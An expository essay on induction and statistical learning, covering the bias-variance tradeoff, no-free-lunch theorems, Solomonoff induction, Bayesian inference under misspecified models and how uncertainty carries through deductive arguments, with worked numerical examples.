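Even with a fair sample from a stable source, a learner can choose a class of models that is too rigid or too flexible. Suppose a seedling's true height, x days after it breaks the surface, is x + 0.1x² millimetres. A gardener who doesn't know this measures it once a day on days 0 to 4. Her measurements are right on average but have a standard deviation, or typical error, of 1 millimetre. She wants to predict the true height on day 5, which will be 7.5 millimetres. She can fit the straight line that comes closest to her five points, or the closest parabola, which has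 the right form. She can also fit a quartic, a curve with five adjustable numbers, that passes exactly through all five points.

Imagine many gardeners, each with their own measurements of the same seedling. Their straight lines will predict different heights, with an average of 6.8 millimetres. This is 0.7 too low, and statisticians call that systematic error the bias. The variance is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from their own average. Together they give the average squared error:

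average squared error = bias² + variance.

| Curve | Bias | Variance | Average squared error | The same with ten measurements a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.7 | 1.1 | 1.59 | 0.60 |
| Parabola | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Quartic | 0 | 251 | 251 | 25.1 |

With one measurement a day, the straight line predicts better than the parabola, although its form is wrong and the parabola's is right. The parabola has one more number to estimate, and measurement errors make that estimate inaccurate. The quartic fits the gardener's data perfectly but typically misses the true height on day 5 by 16 millimetres, an especially large error because day 5 lies outside the period she measured. Taking ten measurements a day cuts every variance to a tenth but leaves the biases unchanged, and the parabola then predicts better than the line. So the best model depends on how much data there is as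 well as on what the world is like.

Large neural networks, which learn by adjusting huge numbers of internal weights, don't fit classical learning theory well. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and others replaced the labels on a set of pictures with random ones. Standard networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks did well on new pictures when trained on the true labels. Classical theory can't explain this success by a limit on the rules the networks can represent, because networks that can fit random labels can represent a great many rules. In 2019 Belkin and others reported that as models grow, their error on new cases first falls and then rises, as classical theory predicts, but falls again once the models are more than large enough to fit the training data exactly. At that size many rules fit the data, and the training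 procedure must somehow favour rules that also work on new cases.

### Does the theorem threaten learning?

The usual criticism of Wolpert's theorem is that it gives equal weight to every possible labelling. This amounts to assuming that the bowls already tried tell us nothing about the others, so it is not neutral. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 comment that the uniform distribution defines a random universe "in which learning is impossible". Wolpert had argued that anyone who prefers other weights must justify them, since for every set of weights that favours one method there is another that favours its rival. They answer that he must also justify his own weights, and the assumption that possible worlds have probabilities at all. Their answer seems right. Without the equal weights, the theorem still shows that any method which uses only data will fail in some situation where another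 method would succeed.

But many methods also need a model. Finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample requires choosing a class of candidate hypotheses, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald think we should judge the method relative to that choice. As long as the class isn't too large for the sample, picking the hypothesis with the fewest errors leads close to the best one in the class, whatever the source of the examples, while picking the one with the most errors leads close to the worst. So the first method has a justification that the second lacks, and anyone with reason to think that the class contains a useful hypothesis has reason to use the first method.

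This moves Hume's question to the choice of class, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept, but they think the question looks different there. They draw on Elliott Sober, who identified a mistake in Hume's reasoning. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions need the same one, such as "nature is uniform", just as everyone has a mother but no one woman is everyone's mother. A baker who expects the next loaf to be safe relies on assumptions about flour and ovens. She can test these separately, though each test will bring assumptions of its own, and the regress has no obvious end.

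Experience with earlier problems can't show us which assumptions to make if every sequence of solutions has equal weight. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by applying the same counting argument again, with each earlier problem as an example, its full solution as the label, and the next problem as an unseen case. The paper illustrates the result with a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for responding to its surroundings, in which only those that respond correctly survive each day. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection can sharpen an existing bias, but it can't create one. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that life did start with a bias, because simple chemical circuits form more often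 than complicated ones.

### Simple worlds

Others look for a bias that suits most real problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints some data. A million zeros have low complexity. Most possible data sets have high complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than data sets. If every string of a given length is equally likely, fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by even ten bits (binary digits). Wolpert's average is therefore almost entirely over patternless data, whereas real data sets, including their labels, can usually be shortened a great deal.

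Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks share this preference for simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into pictures, and networks designed for images still predicted well from them. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to sequences that need long ones, and even untrained language models favoured repetitive sequences. The researchers concluded that no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in deciding how to build learning systems.

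This is reasonable advice for engineers, since nobody has to plan for data without patterns. But versions of the theorem can still hold under more realistic assumptions. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) proves one for cases in which some inputs are much more common than others. The finding that data sets have been simple so far also can't answer Hume, because it is only about the past. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that some of this simplicity could come from the way scientists classify, collect and tidy their observations.

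### Short programs and the choice of language

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner with a bias towards simplicity and no other limit on the patterns it can find. It considers every computer program that could be generating the data, and gives a program that is k bits long a starting weight of 2^(−k). It then predicts with a weighted average of all the programs, and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well. If the data come from a 100-bit program, and the learner is penalised −log₂ p bits for each outcome to which it gave probability p, its total penalty can't exceed 100 bits. Each outcome it gave a probability below one half adds more than one bit, so there will be fewer than 100 of these, however long the sequence.

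Neither people nor machines can run this learner exactly, because no program can compute its predictions. Hilary Putnam pointed out the reason in 1963, and Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff induction*. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence in which each next digit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence has a computable pattern, but the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg concludes that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

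There is a second difficulty, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Any language in which one can write every program can be translated into any other by a translator of fixed length, so the two measures of simplicity never differ by more than some constant. But the constant may be larger than any sample we will ever have. In a language with a short word for "grue" and only a long description of "green", the simplest hypothesis about emeralds is that they are all grue. Ebtekar and colleagues give a numerical example, using whole numbers from 0 to 18 that start again from 0 after 18, like the hours on a clock. Three observations pair 4 with 4, 8 with 8 and 11 with 11. The rule y = x fits them, and so does

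y = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11).

For x = 0, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first belongs to the class of straight lines, which has 19² = 361 members. The second belongs to a class of cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², and that class also has 361 members. The formula that gave 199 examples for one class gives the same number for the other, so class size can't explain why we prefer the line.

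Sterkenburg and colleagues think that many explanations of neural networks overlook that the classical theorems give stronger guarantees to a learner that commits to a small class, however complicated the members of that class are. They know of no theorem showing that a rule will predict better because it is simple. Some bounds do require fewer examples for shorter rules. If we replace ln|H| in the formula with k ln 2, where k is the length of a rule in bits, a rule of 10 bits needs 199 examples and a rule of 100 bits needs 1,447. But this works for any code that the learner fixes in advance, including one that gives the short descriptions to strange cubics. It helps only if the rules that are short in the chosen code also tend to be accurate, which is an assumption about the world.

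Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity has no fixed meaning, and replace it with accessibility. A person with a copy of *Hamlet* can specify its text by saying "the text of *Hamlet*", while someone who has never heard of the play would need the whole text. They therefore measure a program's length for an agent that can look up all the information it already has. They prove that another method can do much better than this ideal learner only if its program already contains information about the data that the agent lacks. On this measure y = x is accessible, because a simple method can settle on it after the first observation, 4 with 4. The cubic is not accessible until the agent has seen all three observations, because a method that singled it out earlier would need a program containing information equivalent to the missing observations.

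This shows only that an agent with unlimited computing power would do nearly as well as it could with any method available to it, not that the next observation will fit the line. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way. He argued that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but that it may be possible to show that it succeeds if any method does. If the world suddenly stopped having patterns, the agent would predict badly, but so would every rival that didn't already know what was coming.

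## What happens when none of the models considered is true?

The gardener who fits straight lines to her seedling's heights can never arrive at the true curve, because it isn't straight. Her hypothesis class is misspecified, which means that no model in it is true. If Box was right, nearly every class that scientists use is misspecified too. The clearest results about misspecification concern agents who learn by Bayes' rule.

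A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis it considers, called the prior. When evidence arrives, the agent multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and these new probabilities are the posterior. For two hypotheses, A and B, the rule is

posterior odds of A against B = prior odds × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B).

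Because of the rescaling, the probabilities add up to 1 even if every hypothesis has predicted badly.

### The closest of the wrong models

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.7, and thinks them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.4 against 0.7 by 0.4/0.7, or 4/7, and each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.3, or 2. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds are (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 800 to 1, in favour of 0.4, even though that hypothesis is false.

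After 100 tosses, luck still makes a large difference. With 45 heads, the odds are more than 400,000 to 1 in favour of 0.4, but with 56 or more, which happens about one time in seven, the evidence favours 0.7. After 1,000 tosses the evidence almost always favours 0.4, typically by about 10²⁹ to 1.

The reason is that 0.4 is closer to the truth by a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) is its probability according to a model, the divergence of the model from the truth is

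D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. It is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which the truth out-predicts the model on each observation. It is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the hypothesis 0.4 and 0.087 for 0.7. The evidence therefore favours 0.4 by about 0.067 nats a toss, which comes to 6.7 nats after 100 tosses, and e^6.7 is about 800.

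Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this result to models with infinitely many parameters and worked out how fast the posterior converges.

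So a high posterior probability shows how a hypothesis compares with its rivals, not whether it is true. If the chance of heads were 0.4, the agent would typically reach odds of 800 to 1 after about 35 tosses, and it couldn't tell that case from the fair coin by the odds alone. If the agent had also considered 0.5, the same 100 tosses would have favoured it over 0.4 by nearly 8 to 1.

Berk also showed that beliefs may never settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) discuss a fair coin and an agent who considers only 0.2 and 0.8, which are equally far from the truth. The odds of 0.8 against 0.2 are 4 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about a million to one in favour of 0.8, and after 45 heads they are about a million to one in favour of 0.2. As the tosses continue, the agent keeps switching between near-certainty in one and near-certainty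 in the other. Beliefs can also fail to settle if the agent's actions affect what it observes, because the closest model may then depend on what the agent does. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that the actions of such an agent sometimes never settle.

However, misspecification is harmless if the class contains models arbitrarily close to the truth. An agent who considers every fraction between 0 and 1 as a possible chance of heads will do very well with a coin whose true chance is irrational. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026) proves a result of this kind for regression trees, which sort cases into groups and predict one value for each group. The true relationship may be a smooth curve that no tree matches exactly, but the prior gives some probability to trees arbitrarily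 close to it, so the posterior still concentrates around the truth.

### Closest for what purpose?

The closest model by Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't always the one a person would call closest. Suppose a pump's true chance of starting is 0.95, but an engineer considers only the hypotheses 0.8 and 0.999. After 95 starts and 5 failures, the data favour 0.8 by about 220 to 1, because a failure has probability 0.2 on that hypothesis and only 0.001 on the other, so each failure counts against 0.999 by a factor of 200. Yet the 0.999 hypothesis predicts 1 failure in 1,000 attempts and 0.8 predicts 200, while the true figure is 50. Bayes' rule favours 0.8 because it gives failures a higher probability. That makes it the better hypothesis if an unexpected failure would be a disaster, but 0.999 would be better for deciding how many spare parts to order.

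The same sensitivity to surprises makes ordinary estimates fragile. If nine measurements of a seedling are 10 millimetres and the gardener types the tenth as 100, the closest bell curve has its centre at 19. Jewson (2026) reviews the remedies in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. The traditional remedy is to use a curve that allows for more extreme errors. More recent methods replace the logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as an observation becomes more surprising, with a milder one.

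That sounds like tampering with the laws of probability. The defence, which Bissiri and others published in 2016, is that Bayes' rule has a second description that doesn't require any model to be true. Among all the ways q of spreading belief over the hypotheses, the posterior is the one that minimizes

(average of −ln likelihood under q) + D(q‖prior).

On this description, the agent compromises between fitting the data and staying near its prior, and may choose a different way to measure fit. Jewson points out that the posterior is then legitimate only for someone who accepts that compromise as the right one. A new measure of fit can also have an arbitrary scale, and if it does, the spread of the resulting beliefs can't be interpreted until someone calibrates the scale.

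### Too much confidence

Even when the closest model is the one the agent wants, the posterior can make the agent too confident about which model that is. Suppose the gardener measures one plant 100 times, assuming that her errors have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre when it is really 3. She will be 95 per cent sure that the true height is within 0.2 millimetres of her average. But averages of 100 measurements have a standard deviation of 0.3 millimetres, so ranges like hers contain the true height only about 49 per cent of the time. Taking 10,000 measurements makes both the range and the typical error ten times smaller, so the figure is still 49 per cent. A bad prior usually matters less as data accumulate, as Jewson notes, but more data generally doesn't fix a misspecified model.

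One repair is to raise each likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. Setting w to 1 gives ordinary updating, while at 0 the agent learns nothing. A learning rate of one half would turn the coin agent's odds of 800 to 1 into about 28 to 1. The gardener needs a rate of 1/9, which widens her range to about 0.6 millimetres either side, so that it contains the true value 95 per cent of the time.

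She could have fixed this mistake by estimating the size of her errors from the data. For subtler mistakes, statisticians have several ways of choosing the learning rate w. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) tested them on regression problems in which the errors depended on the inputs or didn't follow a bell curve. The choice of method affected the spread of belief around the estimates but hardly affected their accuracy. In general, no single learning rate can correct the spread for every quantity in a model.

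### A regression that goes wrong

In some problems the learning rate affects much more than the spread. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) give a simple example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Their models predict a quantity Y as a weighted sum of up to 50 inputs, plus random noise whose variance is the same for every data point. In the simulated data, about half the points, chosen by coin toss, have Y and all the inputs exactly zero, with no noise. For the rest, Y is 0.1 times the sum of four of the inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20.

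So the models are wrong only about the noise. One of them, with four inputs, the true coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, gives the right rule for predicting Y and is the closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The extra points at zero lie exactly where this rule predicts. Yet the Bayesian posterior favoured models with far too many inputs, whose predictions for new cases were poor and less accurate than the models implied. When Grünwald and van Ommen gave every point the same noise variance, as the models assume, the same method worked very well.

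An average of false models can be closer to the truth than any one of them. In the coin example, an agent who kept two-thirds of its belief on 0.4 and one-third on 0.7 would give heads the correct probability of 0.5. Updating doesn't preserve that balance for the coin, but something similar happens in the regression. Models with many inputs can fit the noisy points closely, so they estimate a low level of noise, which suits the points at zero. Away from zero, uncertainty about their many coefficients makes their combined predictions more spread out. The average therefore approximates the uneven noise, which no single model can represent. The combined forecasts had a better logarithmic score than the best single model until there were about 100 data points, although they predicted Y itself poorly. If the model and the prior had been right, such a lead would have had a probability below e⁻³⁰,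 or about one in ten trillion.

The repair, called SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate by testing a series of rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it predicts each data point from the earlier ones. It scores the hypotheses one by one instead of scoring their average, so averaging hypotheses to imitate the noise no longer improves the score. It then keeps the rate with the best total score. In a version of the experiment with curves instead of 50 separate inputs, it chose a rate of about 0.4 for 100 data points. A low rate gives more weight to the prior, which here pulls the unneeded coefficients towards zero. This is why the low rate improved the predictions as well as the spread. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes with the uneven noise and only slightly worse with uniform noise.

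Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example "evilly". Standard Bayes eventually recovered, but it needed much more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. They take this as a sign that it would never recover with infinitely many. They haven't proved this for regression, though Grünwald and John Langford had proved it for a more artificial problem. De Heide, Kirichenko, Mehta and Grünwald (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, found two real data sets on which standard methods failed and a lower learning rate helped, so the effect isn't confined to simulations. Grünwald and van Ommen also acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes can't handle some kinds of misspecification.

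### Checking a model without a rival

An agent who believes that a coin's chance of heads is 0.4 can discover that something is wrong without considering 0.5. If the chance is 0.4, the probability of at least 50 heads in 100 tosses is under 3 per cent, and the probability of at least 500 in 1,000 is about one in ten billion. The agent's odds don't reveal this problem, since after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses they are around 10²⁹ to 1 in favour of 0.4.

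In a posterior predictive check, statisticians simulate new data from the fitted model many times and see whether the real data look like the simulations. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that much of the learning comes from such checks. They object to the view, held by many philosophers and statisticians, that Bayesian inference raises and lowers the probabilities of rival theories until the true one emerges. In social science, they argue, everyone knows that all the models are false, so the honest prior probability of the whole class is 0. They treat the prior, like the rest of the model, as an assumption to test against data.

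Their main example is a study in which Gelman and his colleagues modelled how income affected Americans' votes. The model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. When the researchers let the effect vary, they found a much wider gap between how rich and poor people voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed when they tried to describe ethnic groups separately, so they expanded it again. Another example is a study of what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. The usual model assumed that redrawing shifts the balance towards one party by a constant amount, but a graph showed that the main effect of redrawing was to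 reduce existing bias. The researchers did not at any stage calculate the probability that a model was true.

A model can be checked against data without a rival model, but someone has to choose which feature of the data to compare. Suppose the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails. The hypothesis that the probability of heads is 0.5 passes any check on the number of heads. It fails badly on the number of changes from one toss to the next, which is 99 in 100 tosses, while a fair coin would give about 50.

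Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, centred his reply on this freedom of choice. He agreed that the posterior identifies only the least bad hypotheses and that analysts must check them. To illustrate the problem, he fitted a straight line to 50 points that curve slightly upwards, with a few stray values. Data simulated from the fitted model showed at least as much curvature 11.6 per cent of the time, which is no reason to reject the line. Analysts can keep inventing measures until one rejects the model, or stop early if they want to keep it. Kruschke instead added a term for curvature and an allowance for stray values to the model, then updated by Bayes' rule. The curvature coefficient was about 0.23, and almost certainly between 0.20 and 0.26. He had generated the data from a curve, so the finding of curvature was correct. He also suggested that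 noticing a pattern in a graph may itself be a Bayesian inference by the brain, which has a large stock of possible patterns and prior probabilities for them.

In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) conceded that he might be right about this. They also admitted that they had no good rule for deciding how large a mismatch must be to count, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo had pointed out. Richard Morey and colleagues raised a different objection, that if nobody believes the prior, a failed prediction doesn't refute anything that anybody believed.

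Kruschke's expanded model was clearly better than his check at showing that the curve was real. But he tried a curved model because he had seen a curve in the graph. He could apply Bayes' rule to the new hypothesis only after including it among those he was considering, so his reply doesn't remove the need for some other process to add hypotheses.

### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) did much to establish Bayesian decision theory, knew that an agent's list of possibilities is always a simplification. In his theory, a decision problem consists of states of the world, consequences that the agent cares about, and acts, each of which leads to a consequence in each state. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy certain postulates chooses as if it assigned a probability to each state and a utility,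 or numerical value, to each consequence, and picked the act with the highest expected utility.

Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The states are "good" and "rotten", and the acts are to break the egg into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. Savage called such a problem a small world. Each state groups together a vast number of more detailed ones, and each consequence is really another gamble. A six-egg omelette may make somebody ill, and the saucer does not protect against an infection that nobody can see or smell.

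A small world can be consistent and still give different probabilities from the larger one. Suppose a woman can choose between a ticket that wins a picnic hamper if Saturday is dry and one that wins it if Saturday is wet. She thinks dry and wet equally likely, but she takes the "dry" ticket because the hamper is worth three times as much to her in dry weather. In a small world where winning the hamper is a single consequence with a single value, her choice must mean that she thinks a dry day more likely. If the other prizes also lose two-thirds of their value in the wet, her choices will satisfy all of Savage's postulates, but with a probability of three-quarters for a dry Saturday. Savage knew of such cases and thought there was little danger of being misled by one, but he had no practical test for ruling them out.

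According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage said that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted: in a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Binmore complains that modern Bayesians treat the theory as the rational way to make every choice. Many of them would answer that they have to simplify to calculate anything. That is a fair answer if they also check the small world against evidence from outside it, as Gelman and Shalizi recommend.

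### Possibilities the agent has no concept of

Thinking a possibility very unlikely is different from never having thought of it. Evidence can raise a low probability, but Bayes' rule only updates the probabilities of possibilities the agent has considered. If Stanford is right, Darwin never considered the idea that parent and child grow from the same inherited material.

An agent can add a hypothesis called "something else" to cover the case where none of the models is true, and give it, say, 10 per cent, but can't update without its likelihood. Suppose the coin has alternated for 100 tosses, and the agent compares "something else" with a 0.4 chance of heads. If "something else" means some other fixed chance of heads, with every value equally plausible, the two hypotheses make the observed tosses about equally probable and the odds hardly change. If it means that the coin alternates, the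 odds shift in its favour by a factor of more than 10³⁰. Someone who hasn't thought of alternation can't know which figure to use. Gelman and Shalizi make the same objection, and add that a catch-all hypothesis would generally have a large effect on the other probabilities, so nobody can treat it as a small correction.

Economists have also studied how an agent should revise its probabilities when it thinks of a new possibility. In 2013 Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule under which the new possibility takes probability from the old ones but leaves the odds among them unchanged. After thinking of 0.5, the coin agent would still consider 0.4 to be 800 times as likely as 0.7. This seems right for the coin, but the rule can fail if the discovery bears on the old hypotheses, as it would if the agent had trusted 0.4 because of an argument that assumed there were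 only two kinds of coin. The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. An agent who chooses that probability after seeing the tosses may count them twice, once in thinking of the hypothesis and again in updating on them.

Another approach makes a general allowance for unknown possibilities without listing them. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) gives the agent a posterior over its models and a separate number, ε, that represents its fear that all of them are wrong. The agent uses ε to adjust its estimate of the quantity it cares about, such as a risk, so that in the long run it doesn't underestimate the true value even though its posterior concentrates on a false model. Someone still has to choose ε, and a suitable choice depends on how far the truth lies from the closest model.

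## How much certainty survives a chain of valid deductions?

An agent that suspects its models are wrong still has to reason from them. If the premises of a valid deduction are true, so is the conclusion, but most agents' premises are only probable or close to the truth. The fact that deduction preserves truth doesn't settle whether it also preserves probability or closeness to the truth.

In *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), Dorothy Edgington imagines a student, John, who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying to an appointment elsewhere, and deduces that Dullard will give the lecture. His deduction is valid, but the notice could be wrong and Bright could be lying. If John is 99 per cent sure of each premise, how sure should he be of the conclusion?

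### Adding up the uncertainties

The uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability, so each of John's premises has an uncertainty of 0.01. Edgington proves that the uncertainty of a conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises that entail it. Her proof assumes only that if exactly one of several possibilities must be true, their probabilities add up to 1.

If A entails C, then C is at least as probable as A, because C is true in every situation in which A is true, and perhaps in others. Now consider two premises, A and B. The statement "A and B" is false if either of them is false or both are. Adding their uncertainties counts the cases in which both are false twice, so

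u(A and B) = u(A) + u(B) − p(both false) ≤ u(A) + u(B).

We can join a third premise to this pair in the same way, then a fourth, and so on. The conclusion C follows from all the premises joined together, and therefore

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ).

Edgington illustrates the step for two premises with a matchbox. If two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 times as long as the box, lie lengthwise in it, they must overlap by at least 0.7 of its length. In the same way, if two statements have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7. By the same reasoning, John should be at least 98 per cent sure that Dullard is lecturing.

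Confidence in the premises can guarantee confidence in the conclusion only if the argument is valid. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80 per cent sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must be at least 70 per cent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary will probably beat John at tennis, and John will probably beat Sue, it doesn't follow that Mary would probably beat Sue, because Sue may be the kind of player who beats Mary.

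The premises must also be probable for the same case. Most professional violinists are adults, and most adults can't play the violin, but professional violinists can. The second premise makes it probable that an adult chosen from the whole population can't play, but not an adult chosen from among professional violinists. *On A Proportionality Analysis of Syllogistic Private Reasoning* (2005) shows that none of the standard syllogisms is always safe when "most" replaces "all".

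The guarantee shrinks as the number of premises grows. The table gives the figures for premises that are each 95 per cent probable.

| Number of premises | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion | Probability that all the premises are true, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% |

These figures are not estimates of the conclusion's probability, because the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, the notice could be a hoax and Dullard could happen to turn up anyway.

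All this assumes that degrees of confidence should obey the rules of probability. Edgington defends the assumption with a three-horse race. Suppose a woman thinks each horse has a 50% chance of winning, so her degrees of confidence add up to 1.5. She could then reasonably accept a bet on any horse that pays £12 if it wins and costs £10 if it loses. If she accepts all three bets, she gains £12 once and loses £10 twice, so she is £8 poorer whichever horse wins. Edgington concedes that avoiding such losses is not a very impressive virtue. She would prefer a defence that connected consistency with having the best degrees of confidence possible in the circumstances.

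### When every premise matters

*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), by Ernest Adams and Howard Levine, gives a partial converse. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion depends on all of them, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a valid argument has ten premises, each with a probability of 95 per cent, and no nine of them entail the conclusion. Then for each premise there is a possible situation in which only that premise and the conclusion are false. Imagine twenty equally likely situations, consisting of these ten and ten more in which the premises and the conclusion are all true. Each premise is false in one situation out of twenty, so its probability is 95 per cent, but the conclusion is true in only ten. Anyone who knows only the form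 of the argument and the probabilities of the premises therefore can't guarantee that the conclusion's probability is above 50 per cent.

People often reason safely from far more than twenty uncertain premises, because they don't need all of them to be true. In Adams and Levine's example, 1,000 people say in a telephone survey that they are Democrats, and each report has an uncertainty of 0.02. The uncertainties add up to 20, so the bound guarantees nothing about the claim that all 1,000 are Democrats. But the claim that more than 900 of them are Democrats is at least 80 per cent probable. On average, no more than 20 reports are false, and the claim fails only if at least 100 are. If 100 or more were false over a fifth of the time, the average would be above 20.

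The general rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), divides each premise's uncertainty by a number c and then adds the results. Here c is the size of the smallest set of premises that includes that premise and whose removal makes the argument invalid. Premises that make no difference to the argument add nothing. In the survey, c is 100, so the total is 1,000 × 0.02/100, or 0.2. In John's argument, c is 1 for both premises.

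Even this improved bound is often far too pessimistic, because it allows for very strange connections between the premises. In the twenty situations, for example, if one premise is false, all the others are certain to be true. If the errors in the survey are independent, the probability of 100 or more false reports is below one in 10³⁶.

Adams and Levine also consider someone who compares ten things in pairs. Suppose an expert compares ten signatures in all 45 possible pairs and judges each time that the same person wrote both. If each judgment has an uncertainty of 0.1, the bound guarantees only that the conclusion that one person wrote all ten is at least 50 per cent probable. But if the errors are independent and every way of sorting the signatures by writer was equally likely beforehand, the conclusion is about 98 per cent probable, even when each comparison is right only two times in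 three. Adams and Levine call such arguments "deceptively deductive". The arguments are valid, but most of our confidence in the conclusion comes from the assumption that the errors are independent, which only experience can support.

### The lottery and the preface

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one will win. Someone who believes whatever is at least 99 per cent probable will believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together these beliefs entail that no ticket will win, which is false. The philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced this lottery paradox in 1961. It is consistent with the rule that the uncertainty of a validly deduced conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because here a million uncertainties of one in a million add up to 1.

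David Makinson described a similar problem in 1965. An author believes every statement in her book, but says in the preface that it must contain mistakes. If there are 500 statements, each 99.5 per cent probable and independent of the rest, the probability that all are true is about 8 per cent. She seems right to believe each statement and to expect a mistake, although her beliefs can't all be true.

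One response is to stop assuming that someone who believes each of several statements should believe them all together. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson accepts that it can be rational to hold inconsistent beliefs. He treats the rule for combining beliefs as "lossy", and tries to say when an inconsistent set is worth keeping. This response fits the preface paradox well. Any five of the author's statements are together at least 97.5 per cent probable, so she can safely reason from a few of them at a time.

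Others deny that a high probability is enough for belief. They think the holder of a lottery ticket should believe only that it will very probably lose. People do seem to treat a lottery ticket differently from a newspaper's report of the winning number, which they believe even though the chance of a misprint may be greater than one in a million. Martin Smith explains this by saying that a misprint would call for an explanation, whereas a win for any particular ticket would not. His account handles the lottery well but is less convincing about the preface, because the author has good grounds for each statement and would have to either give up many of them or deny that she has probably made a mistake.

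Edgington thinks the trouble comes from dividing attitudes into belief, disbelief and neither. A patient may sensibly take a harmless treatment that works 40 per cent of the time, though he doesn't believe it will cure him. Degrees of confidence explain why joining two beliefs is nearly safe and joining a million is not. This seems the best explanation of both paradoxes, but an author still has to decide which sentences to assert without attaching a probability.

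### Premises that are nearly true

A statement can be certainly false and still close to the truth. If a hall has 199 seats, someone who has counted them gives "it has 200 seats" a probability of zero, but that statement is more accurate than "it has 50 seats". Probability doesn't measure closeness to the truth, so we need to ask separately how deduction affects it.

Suppose a carpenter treats two shelves as equal if their lengths differ by at most 1 per cent. He copies a second shelf from the first, a third from the second, and so on. Exact equality is transitive (if a = b and b = c, then a = c), but equality to within 1 per cent is not. If every copy is 1 per cent longer than the one before, the tenth copy is 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105, times as long as the original, and the hundredth is about 2.7 times as long. If he had measured every copy against the original, none would have differed from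 it by more than 1 per cent.

*On the Axiomatizability of Quantitative Algebras* (2018) builds a theory of such relations. Let a =_ε b mean that a and b are no more than a distance ε apart. Transitivity gives way to the triangle inequality:

if a =_ε b and b =_δ c, then a =_(ε+δ) c.

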